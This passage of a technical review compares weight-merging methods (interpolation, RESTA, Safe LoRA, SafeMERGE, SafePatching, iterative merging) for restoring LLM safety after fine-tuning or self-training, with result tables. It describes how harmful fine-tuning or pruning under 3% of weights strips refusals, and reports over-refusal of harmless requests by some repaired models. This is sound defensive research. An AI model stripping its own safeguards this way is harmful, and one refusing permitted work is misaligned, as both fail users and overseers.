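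The merge was worst at preserving skill in the two cases with the largest gains. Llama-2 had gained 17.4 points on PubMedQA and Qwen-2.5 had gained 22.4 on GSM8K, and each lost about half of its gain. This could be a problem for self-training, whose appeal depends on large gains. But two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and Qwen-2 kept nearly all of a 12-point gain. Some of the GSM8K gain may also come from learning the expected answer format, since the test counts only exact matches.

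The λ behind these results is uncertain. Djuhera and colleagues print the merged model as θ₁ + αθ₀ and report that α = 0.5 worked best. That formula adds the weights without averaging them, which would make every weight about 1.5 times its normal size and should break the model. Scores on general tests hardly changed, so the merge probably used a different formula. If they divided the sum by 1.5 to restore the scale, then λ was about 0.67, and the parabolas predict that merging keeps 89% of the gain but removes only 56% of the harm. The measured results look more like those expected at λ = 0.5.

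The merge also failed to recover any instruction-following. Fine-tuning had lowered IFEval scores by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, and merging lowered them slightly further in all eight cases. These differences are tiny, but the merged models consistently scored below both of their parents, which is another reason to question how Djuhera and colleagues built them. They also had less incentive to get the best results from merging, because it competed with their own method.

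### RESTA and the safety vector

A different way to repair a fine-tuned model is to leave all of its training in place and add something that makes it safer. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned start on harmful questions with helpful answers, until it complies with them. Call its weights θ_h.
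2. Subtract those weights from the aligned start to get a *safety vector*, δ = θ₀ − θ_h, which points from the unsafe copy back to the safe model.
3. Add a fraction γ of that vector to the model that was fine-tuned on the useful task:

θ_RESTA = θ₁ + γ(θ₀ − θ_h)

Bhardwaj and colleagues get a safety vector by undoing an aligned model's safety training with a small harmful dataset. This changes little else in the model, so the vector should mostly represent safety. They avoid the more obvious method, subtracting the pretrained base from the aligned model, because alignment also teaches a model to be helpful and the difference would contain both.

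The RESTA experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, programming and mathematics, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Each type of training had its own safety vector, computed from only 100 harmful questions and used for every task with γ = 0.5. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the table gives the percentage it judged unsafe, averaged over the five tasks.

| Test | Aligned start | LoRA: fine-tuned → RESTA | All weights: fine-tuned → RESTA |
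|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.2 | 33.6 → 13.2 | 22.2 → 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 → 5.9 | 10.6 → 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 → 10.3 | 12.0 → 2.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 → 2.5 | 4.8 → 0.7 |

The CATQA results make the method look better than it is, because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CATQA. But the vector worked at least as well on the other three tests, so the model can't just have learned to refuse particular questions.

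RESTA also reduced task performance only slightly. After LoRA training on programming, for instance, the number of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a 164-problem programming test, rose from 19 (11.6%) to 26 (15.9%), and RESTA lowered it to 24 (14.6%). In mathematics, RESTA kept the whole gain. The reductions were even smaller when training updated all the weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues also varied γ for the Chinese model and found that task performance stayed close to its original level up to γ = 1, while safety rose to the level of the aligned starting model, so their default of 0.5 was conservative, at least for that model.

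The repair was less complete in other languages. When Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CATQA into Vietnamese, the LoRA-trained models gave unsafe replies to 54% of questions before RESTA and 27% after it, compared with 10% for the original aligned model. Their Chinese results need checking, because three of the figures after full fine-tuning are identical to three of the Vietnamese figures after LoRA.

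After full fine-tuning, the repaired models gave fewer unsafe replies on DangerousQA than the aligned starting model, which might mean they had become a little too ready to refuse. None of the skill tests checked for this with harmless requests that sound alarming.

### Why the two methods behave differently

Interpolation undoes a fraction of every weight change made in training. RESTA keeps those changes and shifts the weights in one chosen direction. If training damaged safety only along that direction, RESTA is clearly better, because it can repair the damage and keep all the skill gained in training.

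Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that this is roughly what happens. They write the task vector τ as a useful change minus some amount c of the safety vector (they call this amount λ, but it isn't a mixing weight):

τ = useful change − cδ

Interpolation gives λ × (useful change) − λcδ, so it scales skill and damage by the same factor. RESTA adds γδ, which gives (useful change) − (c − γ)δ. The damage disappears when γ = c, and a larger γ moves the model further in the safety direction than the aligned model it started from.

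However, a model can lose safety in more than one direction. Suppose three numbers describe how far training has moved a model. The first is for skill, and the other two are for separate directions that affect safety, where negative values are less safe. The aligned starting model is at (0, 0, 0), the fine-tuned model is at (1, −0.5, −0.4), and the safety vector is (0, 1, 0).

| Model | Skill | Safety, direction A | Safety, direction B |
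|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Interpolated, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| RESTA, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

RESTA keeps all the skill and fully repairs the damage along direction A, but it leaves the damage along direction B unrepaired because the harmful training never revealed that direction. Interpolation halves the damage along both directions without requiring knowledge of either. If the safety vector also overlaps with skill, as in (−0.6, 1, 0), RESTA's model ends up at (0.7, 0, −0.4) and loses almost a third of its skill.

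Recent work makes both complications look likely. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is spread over many directions in the weights and overlaps with useful abilities. In one experiment, fine-tuning left a safety-trained Llama-2-7B with an unsafety score of 53.8, averaged over four kinds of attack. Freezing the half of its weights that seemed most relevant to safety cut the score to 18.4, so training could still damage safety by changing the other half.

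Overlap with skill may also explain why RESTA did so much worse when Djuhera and colleagues tried it. Over the same eight cases, it removed 89% of the harm added on DirectHarm, slightly more than Farn and colleagues' merge, but kept only 17% of the task gain. Even for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where Bhardwaj and colleagues had found no loss of skill, it kept less than half. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't get the original harmful dataset and used others, one of which produced a Llama-2 that gave harmful replies to 94% of DirectHarm requests. More thorough harmful training probably produces a longer safety vector, and the same γ then moves the model further. *EnchTable* (2025) scales its safety vector on the view that too large a vector interferes with the task. Another possible cause is DARE, which randomly drops changes. It made Djuhera and colleagues' repaired models safer but less skilled, whereas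 Bhardwaj and colleagues had found it made little difference.

A vector can also be too weak. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), fine-tuning had damaged safety much more severely, and RESTA's published settings did not restore it. The researchers had to build a stronger vector and let it change more parts of the network. The right γ depends on how the vector was made and how much damage there is, so one has to measure safety to set it rather than simply copy γ = 0.5.

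### Merging compared with a little safety data

RESTA needs harmful examples to build its vector, so it gives up one attraction of interpolation, which is needing no safety data at all. Djuhera and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage is small. They also tried SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the task data during fine-tuning. With 2,500 public examples, the totals for the three methods were as follows.

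| Method | Safety data | Task gain kept | Added harm removed, DirectHarm | Added harm removed, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with the aligned start | None | 65% | 82% | 60% |
| RESTA | Harmful examples | 17% | 89% | 65% |
| SafeInstruct | 2,500 safe answers | 100% | 102% | 108% |

SafeInstruct performed best on every measure, but it failed in one case, Llama-2 on PubMedQA, where it removed almost none of the harm while merging removed more than half. It was also much weaker with only 100 examples.

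*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that replaying safety examples during fine-tuning worked better than a merging method. The best approach stored harmful prompts with the aligned model's outputs and trained the model to keep reproducing those outputs. The merging method, MagMax, compares two fine-tuned models weight by weight and keeps whichever change from the pretrained base is larger. MagMax doesn't average the weights, so this result isn't strong evidence against interpolation.

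One safety example may be enough to restore a model's safety after training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR on HEx-PHI rose after the model was trained to write database queries, and that fine-tuning on a single safety example brought it back to zero. This did not hurt the model's scores on database queries or general tests.

Safety training can reduce a model's abilities far more when the model has learned to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training after reasoning training cut average reasoning accuracy by 7% with one kind of safety data and by 31% with another, and the second kind restored more safety. Since most self-training loops aim to improve reasoning, merging may have its best chance of outperforming retraining on these models. None of these studies compares the two on such a model, and a merge that lost 35% of the gain wouldn't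 clearly preserve more reasoning ability than retraining.

### What carries over to self-training

A self-trained checkpoint is trained from an aligned model, just as a fine-tuned one is, so merging it once with that model after a short round of self-training would probably restore at least some safety.

How much safety merging would restore is harder to estimate. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning added between 6 and 23 percentage points of harmful replies. The refusal rate of Liu and colleagues' self-trained models fell by about 25 points, and the reasoning training in *Safety Tax* raised the harmful score of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 16.7 to 60.4. If merging removed the same 82% of the damage, about 5 points would remain for Liu and colleagues' models and about 8 for the Qwen model. But larger damage may come from larger changes to the weights, for which the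 parabolas are less accurate.

The type of training also differs. Djuhera and colleagues' LoRA add-ons changed only two kinds of matrix in each layer, while a self-training loop may update every weight by reinforcement learning. RESTA worked better after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, which is somewhat reassuring. On CATQA, it removed 87% of the added harm in fully fine-tuned models and 65% in LoRA models. But RESTA adds a safety vector, and plain interpolation after full training could turn out differently.

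RESTA would suit a loop in one respect, because its vector can be computed once from the aligned start and reused. Reusing it depends on self-training weakening safety in the same direction as training on harmful answers does. One vector worked after training on languages, code and mathematics, which suggests that the directions overlap a good deal, but all of those runs used supplied data and lasted one round. Adding the vector every round could also push the model further and further past the aligned start, so a developer would have to decide whether γ is the amount added per round or in total.

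The missing experiment is small. Liu and colleagues' runs began with safety-trained models, so anyone who repeated them would have both checkpoints needed for a merge. They could then test nine values of λ on mathematics and on harmful requests without further training, and see whether the 65% and 82% figures hold for a model that taught itself.

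## Experiments that merge only some layers or directions

Uniform interpolation undoes the same fraction of training in every weight, including weights that did not contribute to the loss of safety. Suppose all the new skill from fine-tuning were in one layer and all the damage to safety were in another. A merge at λ = 0.5 would halve both changes, whereas resetting only the damaged layer would fully restore safety without losing any skill. If every layer contributed equally to both, choosing layers would have no advantage over uniform interpolation.

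### Are safety-relevant weights few and separate?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusals but not for other work. They scored each weight by

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then picked weights that ranked high on the first list but not on the second. Removing less than 3% of the weights this way raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90%. Removing the top safety weights without excluding those on the second list also wrecked the model's general ability, and its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% to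 about 35%.

The targeted removal did not separate safety from ability as cleanly as it seems, because Wei and colleagues counted ability as preserved if accuracy stayed above 50%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove roughly 40% of the model's margin over guessing. Their experiment on directions within each weight matrix is more convincing. Removing a few safety directions, after excluding any overlap with the main directions for ordinary instructions, raised the ASR to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

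Removing weights shows which ones refusals depend on, but fine-tuning may weaken safety by changing others. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, its attack success rate (ASR) reached 94%. Freezing the 48% of weights most important for safety made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered the ASR only to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, a selective merge should target the harmful changes from fine-tuning, which may not be in the parts of the model where refusals originate.

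Later work questions whether a fixed set of safety weights exists. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated such searches with ten sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights found in all ten searches by the number found in at least one. With Wei and colleagues' scores and the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, the result was 0.29, or 0.18 after excluding weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. But with ten searches, this ratio can be low even when the results mostly overlap. A score of 0.29 is compatible with a shared core that makes up as much as 80% of the weights found in each search, while ten random selections of 1% would score practically zero. There may well be a shared core of safety weights, with the other weights found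 depending on the requests used.

A stronger objection to methods that look for a "safety direction" by subtracting a pretrained base from its aligned version is that the directions they find may not separate harm from skill. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay along chosen directions. For Qwen-2.5-3B, keeping the strongest half of the aligned-minus-base directions retained 33% of the accuracy gain and 42% of the added harmfulness. Keeping a random half retained 25% and 19%. The alignment directions therefore affected both skill and harm more than random ones did, but were no better at separating the two.

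How a model was trained for safety may affect how easily its safety can be separated from the rest of the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changed the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to the model's main directions, with a similarity below 0.1, while training all the weights gave similarities above 0.4.

The evidence on layers is mixed too. *SLDR* (2026) found that strengthening most layers of Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected refusals, while strengthening a few increased or decreased them a lot. But *NeuronTune* (2025) found units important for safety in every layer of the same model. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) took a merge that had improved safety, reset layers to their earlier values, and found that most resets reduced safety. Choosing layers is therefore unlikely to isolate all the damage, though it could still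 work better than treating every layer the same.

### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repairs a model after LoRA fine-tuning, one weight matrix at a time. ΔW denotes the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix.

1. Subtract the unaligned weights, usually the pretrained base, from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build a matrix that should keep only the part of an update that agrees with V. The exact version is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and a version that is about 250 times faster to compute is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
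3. Measure how much the direction of the update changes when C acts on it, using cosine similarity: ρ = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖).
4. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

The exact version has a mathematical problem when V is square, as it is for the Llama-2 matrices that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned. The inverse in the formula then exists only if V is invertible, in which case Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Their exact version did make the model safer, so the code presumably computed an approximate inverse.

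The fast version also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. For a square matrix, C multiplies the update, on average over all directions, by the typical difference between an aligned weight and its unaligned counterpart, which is tiny. Safe LoRA therefore nearly erases the update in the selected layers, which is close to merging them at λ = 0, unless the update lies mostly in the few directions where V is largest.

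One result fits this reading very well. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 3.03% to 95.76%, and applying C to every layer brought it back to 3.03%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, also returned to about its original level (6.34, compared with 6.31).

Merging selectively matters when fine-tuning has taught the model a useful skill. Hsu and colleagues trained the same model to summarise 1,000 dialogues, with the 100 harmful examples mixed in. Its summary score rose from 34% to 50.7%, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 45.5%. Changing only 11% of the layers lowered the ASR to 8.8% and the summary score to 49.8%. This kept 95% of the gain in summary score and removed 86% of the increase in ASR.

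Safe LoRA also worked after training on harmless data, which is closer to self-training. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 86.7%, and Safe LoRA cut it to 6.7% while improving the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. Llama-3-8B was harder to repair. On the summary task with harmful examples, Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of the model's layers, and the ASR fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Mixing safety examples into training gave a slightly lower ASR of 8.5%.

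### How SafeMERGE chooses layers

SafeMERGE, the method that Djuhera and colleagues proposed, uses the same score ρ but merges the layers that fail the test. It merges them with a *safe partner*, which is the aligned start after further LoRA training on safety examples. If ΔW_f is the task update and ΔW_s the safe partner's update, then

new update = λΔW_f + (1 − λ)ΔW_s if ρ < τ

new update = ΔW_f if ρ ≥ τ

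Here λ is the paper's α. In a small example, each layer has only two weights, with V = (0.3, 0.4), τ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8.

| Layer | Task update | After C | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.144, 0.192) | 0.96 | Keep (0.4, 0.3) |
| B | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.18 | Merge |
| C | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.15, −0.2) | 1.00 | Keep (−0.3, −0.4) |

If the safe partner's update for layer B is (0.1, 0.3), the merged update is 0.8 × (0.4, −0.2) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.3) = (0.34, −0.10).

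The test gives layer C a perfect score even though its update, −V, completely cancels the alignment training. Djuhera and colleagues say the test catches updates that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but ρ is the same for ΔW and −ΔW, so the test can't detect opposed updates. If self-training weakens refusals by partly reversing safety training, SafeMERGE could leave the most damaged layers unchanged.

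### SafeMERGE on four models

The test still worked well in practice. The table gives the results for the eight combinations of model and task on which Djuhera and colleagues also tried uniform merging. The last two columns compare SafeMERGE with the uniform merge, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy, %: fine-tuned → SafeMERGE | Harmful replies on DirectHarm, % | Harmful replies on HEx-PHI, % | Accuracy vs uniform | DirectHarm vs uniform |
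|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 27.4 → 27.0 | 27.8 → 7.5 | 16.4 → 5.7 | +1.1 | −2.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 72.6 → 72.2 | 12.5 → 8.1 | 6.2 → 4.3 | +7.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.2 → 78.5 | 28.3 → 8.8 | 14.7 → 6.3 | +1.4 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 78.8 → 79.0 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 12.2 → 6.8 | +1.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 70.1 → 72.9 | 25.3 → 8.2 | 16.8 → 7.5 | +3.6 | −9.2 |
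| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 79.6 → 80.3 | 26.0 → 8.5 | 13.2 → 5.9 | +1.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.0 → 78.4 | 22.1 → 10.1 | 17.3 → 10.3 | +12.7 | −7.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 78.8 → 79.5 | 20.2 → 11.1 | 17.8 → 8.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |

Over the eight cases combined, SafeMERGE kept 107% of the task gain and removed 129% of the added harm on DirectHarm. Safe LoRA kept as much of the gain but removed only 62% of the added harm. The uniform merge kept 65% of the gain and removed 82% of the added harm.

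SafeMERGE's accuracy advantage over uniform merging was largest in the two cases where uniform merging had lost about half of a big gain. In five of the eight cases, the advantage was less than two points. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so chance could explain the differences of 1.1 and 1.4 points for the Llama models. For Llama-2 trained on PubMedQA, SafeMERGE and the uniform merge were equally safe on DirectHarm.

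### How much of the advantage comes from choosing layers?

SafeMERGE and uniform merging differ at once in which layers they merge, how strongly they merge them, and which model they merge with. The uniform merge used the aligned starting model, while SafeMERGE used a model with extra safety training. SafeMERGE's safety advantage on DirectHarm was larger when that model was safer relative to the starting model.

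| Model | Harmful replies, %: aligned start | Harmful replies, %: safe partner | Difference, points | SafeMERGE's average advantage over uniform, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 9.2 |

The order is the same in the last two columns. Four models are too few to be sure, but the safer partner probably accounts for much of the improvement in safety. A safer partner also explains how a merge could remove more than 100% of the added harm.

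SafeMERGE may have preserved skill partly because it merged more gently than the uniform merge did. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, it merged 28 of 64 LoRA updates at λ = 0.8. Counting each update equally, and unmerged ones as λ = 1, the average λ was 0.91. For Qwen-2, it merged 34 of 56 updates at λ = 0.7, for an average of 0.82. The uniform merge gave much more weight to the aligned start, probably about half. A uniform merge with the safe partner at λ ≈ 0.9 would show how much selecting layers helps, but Djuhera and colleagues do not report one.

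The threshold sweep comes closest to testing whether choosing layers helps. Raising the threshold τ merges more layers with the safe partner, and at τ = 1 every layer is merged. As τ rose, safety improved and task accuracy fell, but merging only eight layers already reduced harm a lot. This is decent evidence that choosing layers helps, though a uniform merge that gives the safe partner less weight might offer a similar trade-off.

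In the other ablations, the best λ was usually between 0.6 and 0.9, and DARE did about as well as plain averaging. TIES was unreliable. With it, Qwen-2.5 scored 56.7% on GSM8K, close to its 54.6% before training.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting layers by the Euclidean size of the change instead of by the cosine similarity ρ. Llama-3.1's GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1%, which they take as evidence that cosine similarity is the better criterion. But the original model had scored 73.8% without any mathematics training, so a poor choice of layers alone can hardly explain the result.

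### Needless refusals

Djuhera and colleagues did not test whether SafeMERGE makes a model refuse harmless requests, so overcaution could explain some of its low harm scores.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, measured needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. Their method, SafePatching, makes two copies of an aligned model. It trains one copy away from harmful answers and the other towards them, then subtracts the original weights from each to get two patches. The first patch reduces unsafe answers and the second reduces needless refusals, so their effects conflict.

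To limit the conflict, SafePatching finds the weights that matter most to each patch and gives priority to those that matter to the safety patch but not to the other. It then drops a random share of the changes and adds what remains to the original model:

θ_new = θ₀ + (a × safety patch + b × over-refusal patch) / p

where p is the share of changes kept and a and b set the strength of each patch. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat under jailbreaks, using harmful requests that were not in the training data, and on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless requests that sound alarming.

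| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded, % | Refusals on XSTest, % | Refusals on OKTest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Safety patch only | 7.0 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Over-refusal patch only | 86.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both patches, plain task arithmetic | 7.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| SafePatching | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| RESTA | 35.5 | 66.3 | 41.6 |

Selecting weights made no difference to jailbreaks compared with plain task arithmetic, but it more than halved needless refusals. The counts are small, and the improvement over the original model on XSTest is only about a dozen requests. Adding a safety vector to a model that has lost no safety can do harm. With RESTA, the model refused far more harmless requests and also became easier to jailbreak.

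### Masks and softer projections

Subspace-oriented fusion selects individual entries of the task vector instead of whole layers. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) multiplies each entry by a mask, which can be either all-or-nothing or continuous, and then combines the result with the aligned weights. For a single task, this is interpolation with a separate mixing weight for each entry:

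θⱼ = θ₀ⱼ + λmⱼτⱼ

where mⱼ is the mask value and τⱼ is the change that training made. If λ = 0.8, an entry with mⱼ = 1 keeps 80% of its change and one with mⱼ = 0.25 keeps 20%. This gives much finer control than one λ per layer, but everything depends on the mask. Li and colleagues' results suggest that one fitted to a single set of harmful requests could miss weights that matter for others.

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fuses a small number of safety directions instead, which requires a matrix decomposition that SafeMERGE avoids. Because a hard projection can discard useful parts of an update, *CSULoRA* (2026) leaves the part that agrees fully with the aligned-minus-base directions unchanged and gradually shrinks the rest. This would lose less skill, but it still relies on the directions that Ponkshe and colleagues found to separate skill from harm poorly.

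### What each method needs

| Method | Safety or harmful data | Unaligned reference model | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform interpolation | None | No | λ |
| Safe LoRA | None | Yes | τ, or the number of layers |
| SafeMERGE | Safety examples for the partner | Yes | τ and λ |
| SafeInstruct | Safety examples during training | No | Number of examples |
| SafePatching | Harmful examples | No | Patch strengths and shares to keep |

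The data column leaves out the harmful requests needed for testing and tuning.

The reference model is usually easy to get for open models, since many developers publish both the base and the aligned version. Hsu and colleagues found that an aligned model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples works about as well when no base model is available, but Safe LoRA then needs harmful data, which it otherwise doesn't.

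Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples for SafeMERGE's safe partner. The safest versions used 500 or 1,000, compared with 2,500 for SafeInstruct. Averaged over the eight cases, SafeMERGE gave 3.1 points fewer harmful replies than SafeInstruct on DirectHarm, which is a real advantage in safety. It also scored 0.6 points higher on the tasks, a negligible difference.

SafeInstruct can also work with very few safety examples. Djuhera and colleagues mixed only ten into TSpecLLM, a set of questions about telecom standards. Averaged over the four models, harmful replies on DirectHarm fell from 19.9% to 11.6% with SafeInstruct and to 9.4% with SafeMERGE. The two methods' task scores were within half a point of each other. Someone who controls the training data could reasonably try SafeInstruct first.

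A self-training loop makes SafeMERGE somewhat more attractive relative to SafeInstruct. SafeInstruct has to add its safety examples in every round, and a loop that uses only reinforcement learning would need an extra training step for them. SafeMERGE trains its partner model once and can reuse it, as long as the partner and the self-trained checkpoint are both compared with the original aligned model.

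### Would the threshold survive several rounds?

The best threshold τ for SafeMERGE varied little in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, from 0.65 for Qwen-2 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1. They mostly tuned τ on the same benchmarks they reported. In one check, they chose it on 20% of the data and got consistent results on the remaining 80%. These results support using a similar threshold for another short fine-tuning run, but not for later rounds of a self-improvement loop.

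The main difficulty is that ρ does not depend on the size of an update. If layer A's update in the small example grew from (0.4, 0.3) to (1.2, 0.9) over several rounds, its score would stay at 0.96 and SafeMERGE would still leave it unchanged. Under the parabola approximation, any safety loss from that update would be nine times as large. A threshold that worked after one round could therefore miss a safety loss that grows over later rounds.

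Measuring only the latest round's change would make this worse, because each small change could pass the test while the total kept growing. Measuring from the aligned starting model at least captures the total change. Limiting the size of that change, as well as testing its direction, would address the problem more directly.

The appropriate threshold τ for Safe LoRA depends on the model used to compute the reference directions V. When Djuhera and colleagues computed V for Qwen-2 from a safety-tuned model instead of the usual aligned one, Safe LoRA selected mostly the same layers, but at different values of τ. A developer who updates the reference during a loop would therefore have to retune τ.

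SafePatching tests repeated updates, although each step adds safety training rather than new skills. Zhao, Hu and colleagues patched Llama-2 in three steps, using harmful data about drug abuse, animal abuse and misinformation. Averaged over the steps, unsafe answers fell from 24.8% to 8.4%, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell from 8% to 4.3%. A rival method, NPO, eliminated unsafe answers but refused 99.5% of the harmless requests. A developer who retunes τ each round therefore needs harmless requests in the tuning set, because a model like that would look perfect on harmful requests alone.

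## Experiments that merge in every round of training

A self-training loop can merge weights after every round instead of once at the end. The developer then has to choose which earlier weights to merge with. A *fixed anchor* is the aligned starting weights, used in every round, while a *moving anchor* is the weights from which the current round began. Both choices give the same model after one round, but they can give very different models after several.

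### What the anchor does over several rounds

Suppose that every round of training adds the same change δ to the weights it starts from. Let dₜ be how far the merged model is from the aligned start after round t. Then

fixed anchor: dₜ = λ(dₜ₋₁ + δ)

moving anchor: dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + λδ

A fixed anchor shrinks the changes from every round so far, while a moving anchor shrinks only the newest change. The displacements below are in units of δ, with λ = 0.5.

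| Round | No merging | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 | 5 |

With a fixed anchor, the displacement approaches λδ/(1 − λ), which is δ at λ = 0.5 and 4δ at λ = 0.8. With a moving anchor, it grows without limit. If safety loss grows with the square of displacement, as in the favourable parabola, ten rounds without merging cause 100 times the loss of a single unmerged round. At λ = 0.5, merging with a moving anchor reduces that to 25 times, and merging with a fixed anchor reduces it to about the loss of a single unmerged round.

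The fixed anchor limits skill just as much. At λ = 0.5, the merged model never gets further than the checkpoint reached by one round of ordinary training, so a developer could stop there and skip the other nine rounds. Merging with a fixed anchor in a loop is only worthwhile if the model learns something in later rounds that it didn't learn in the first. Still assuming that every round makes the same update, the moving anchor only makes each round's change smaller, so ten rounds at λ = 0.5 end up where five unmerged rounds would.

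The anchors also differ in how they treat a single bad round. If the changes are δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the displacement after three rounds at λ = 0.5 is

fixed anchor: ⅛δ₁ + ¼δ₂ + ½δ₃

moving anchor: ½δ₁ + ½δ₂ + ½δ₃

Merging with a fixed anchor halves the damage from the first round each time, but it also halves any skill that later rounds don't renew. If the anchor moves, half of that damage stays in the weights unless later training happens to reverse it.

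### Why real rounds differ

Real rounds of training don't necessarily add the same δ each time. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* argues that once a model has nothing more to learn from its own data, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which the model imitates its own earlier outputs.

Training may also slow down as it approaches a goal. Suppose that each round closes half of the remaining distance to target weights T. Without merging, the model covers 50%, 75% and 88% of the distance in three rounds. With a moving anchor at λ = 0.5, it covers 25%, 44% and 58%, and eventually reaches T, as it would without merging. With a fixed anchor at the same λ, it covers 25%, 31% and 33%, and never gets beyond a third. If the model at T is unsafe, a moving anchor therefore only delays the loss of safety.

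Successive rounds may also push the weights in different directions. If every change has the same length and is at right angles to all the others, ten unmerged rounds move the model about 3.2 times the length of one change, rather than ten times. The simple sequences above are therefore more useful for comparing the two anchors than for predicting how any particular loop will behave.

### Iterative Model Merging

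Yuan and colleagues use a fixed anchor in their method, Iterative Model Merging. In each round they fine-tune the current model on its own correct solutions, apply DARE to the resulting change in weights, and average the result with the original model at λ = 0.5. The next round starts from the merged model.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama2-7B on GSM8K or MATH for three rounds. The baselines were the same loop without merging, a version that mixed in some data from earlier rounds, and a version that kept all of it.

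On the kind of problem used for training, the three comparison methods began to lose accuracy in the first or second round. The merged models avoided this decline and performed best. Yuan and colleagues say both that merging avoids collapse and that it delays collapse, and three rounds are too few to tell which is right.

Their tests on other problems are more relevant to safety, because they measure abilities that the training didn't target. SVAMP and ASDiv contain simple arithmetic word problems, MathQA has multiple-choice mathematics questions, and MMLU-STEM covers science and mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each round shown as trained → merged.

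| Stage | Qwen 1.5B, SVAMP | Qwen 1.5B, ASDiv | Qwen 1.5B, MathQA | Qwen 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | Llama2-7B, SVAMP | Llama2-7B, ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 53.6 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 59.0 → 69.2 | 72.5 → 76.4 | 24.9 → 57.3 | 40.1 → 52.6 | 30.1 → 38.0 | 42.9 → 51.2 |
| Round 2 | 58.6 → 58.2 | 64.8 → 59.6 | 33.4 → 54.1 | 47.9 → 53.4 | 35.1 → 39.0 | 46.7 → 52.3 |
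| Round 3 | 60.2 → 64.7 | 70.8 → 73.4 | 12.8 → 53.4 | 41.7 → 54.5 | 33.5 → 38.5 | 41.4 → 52.7 |

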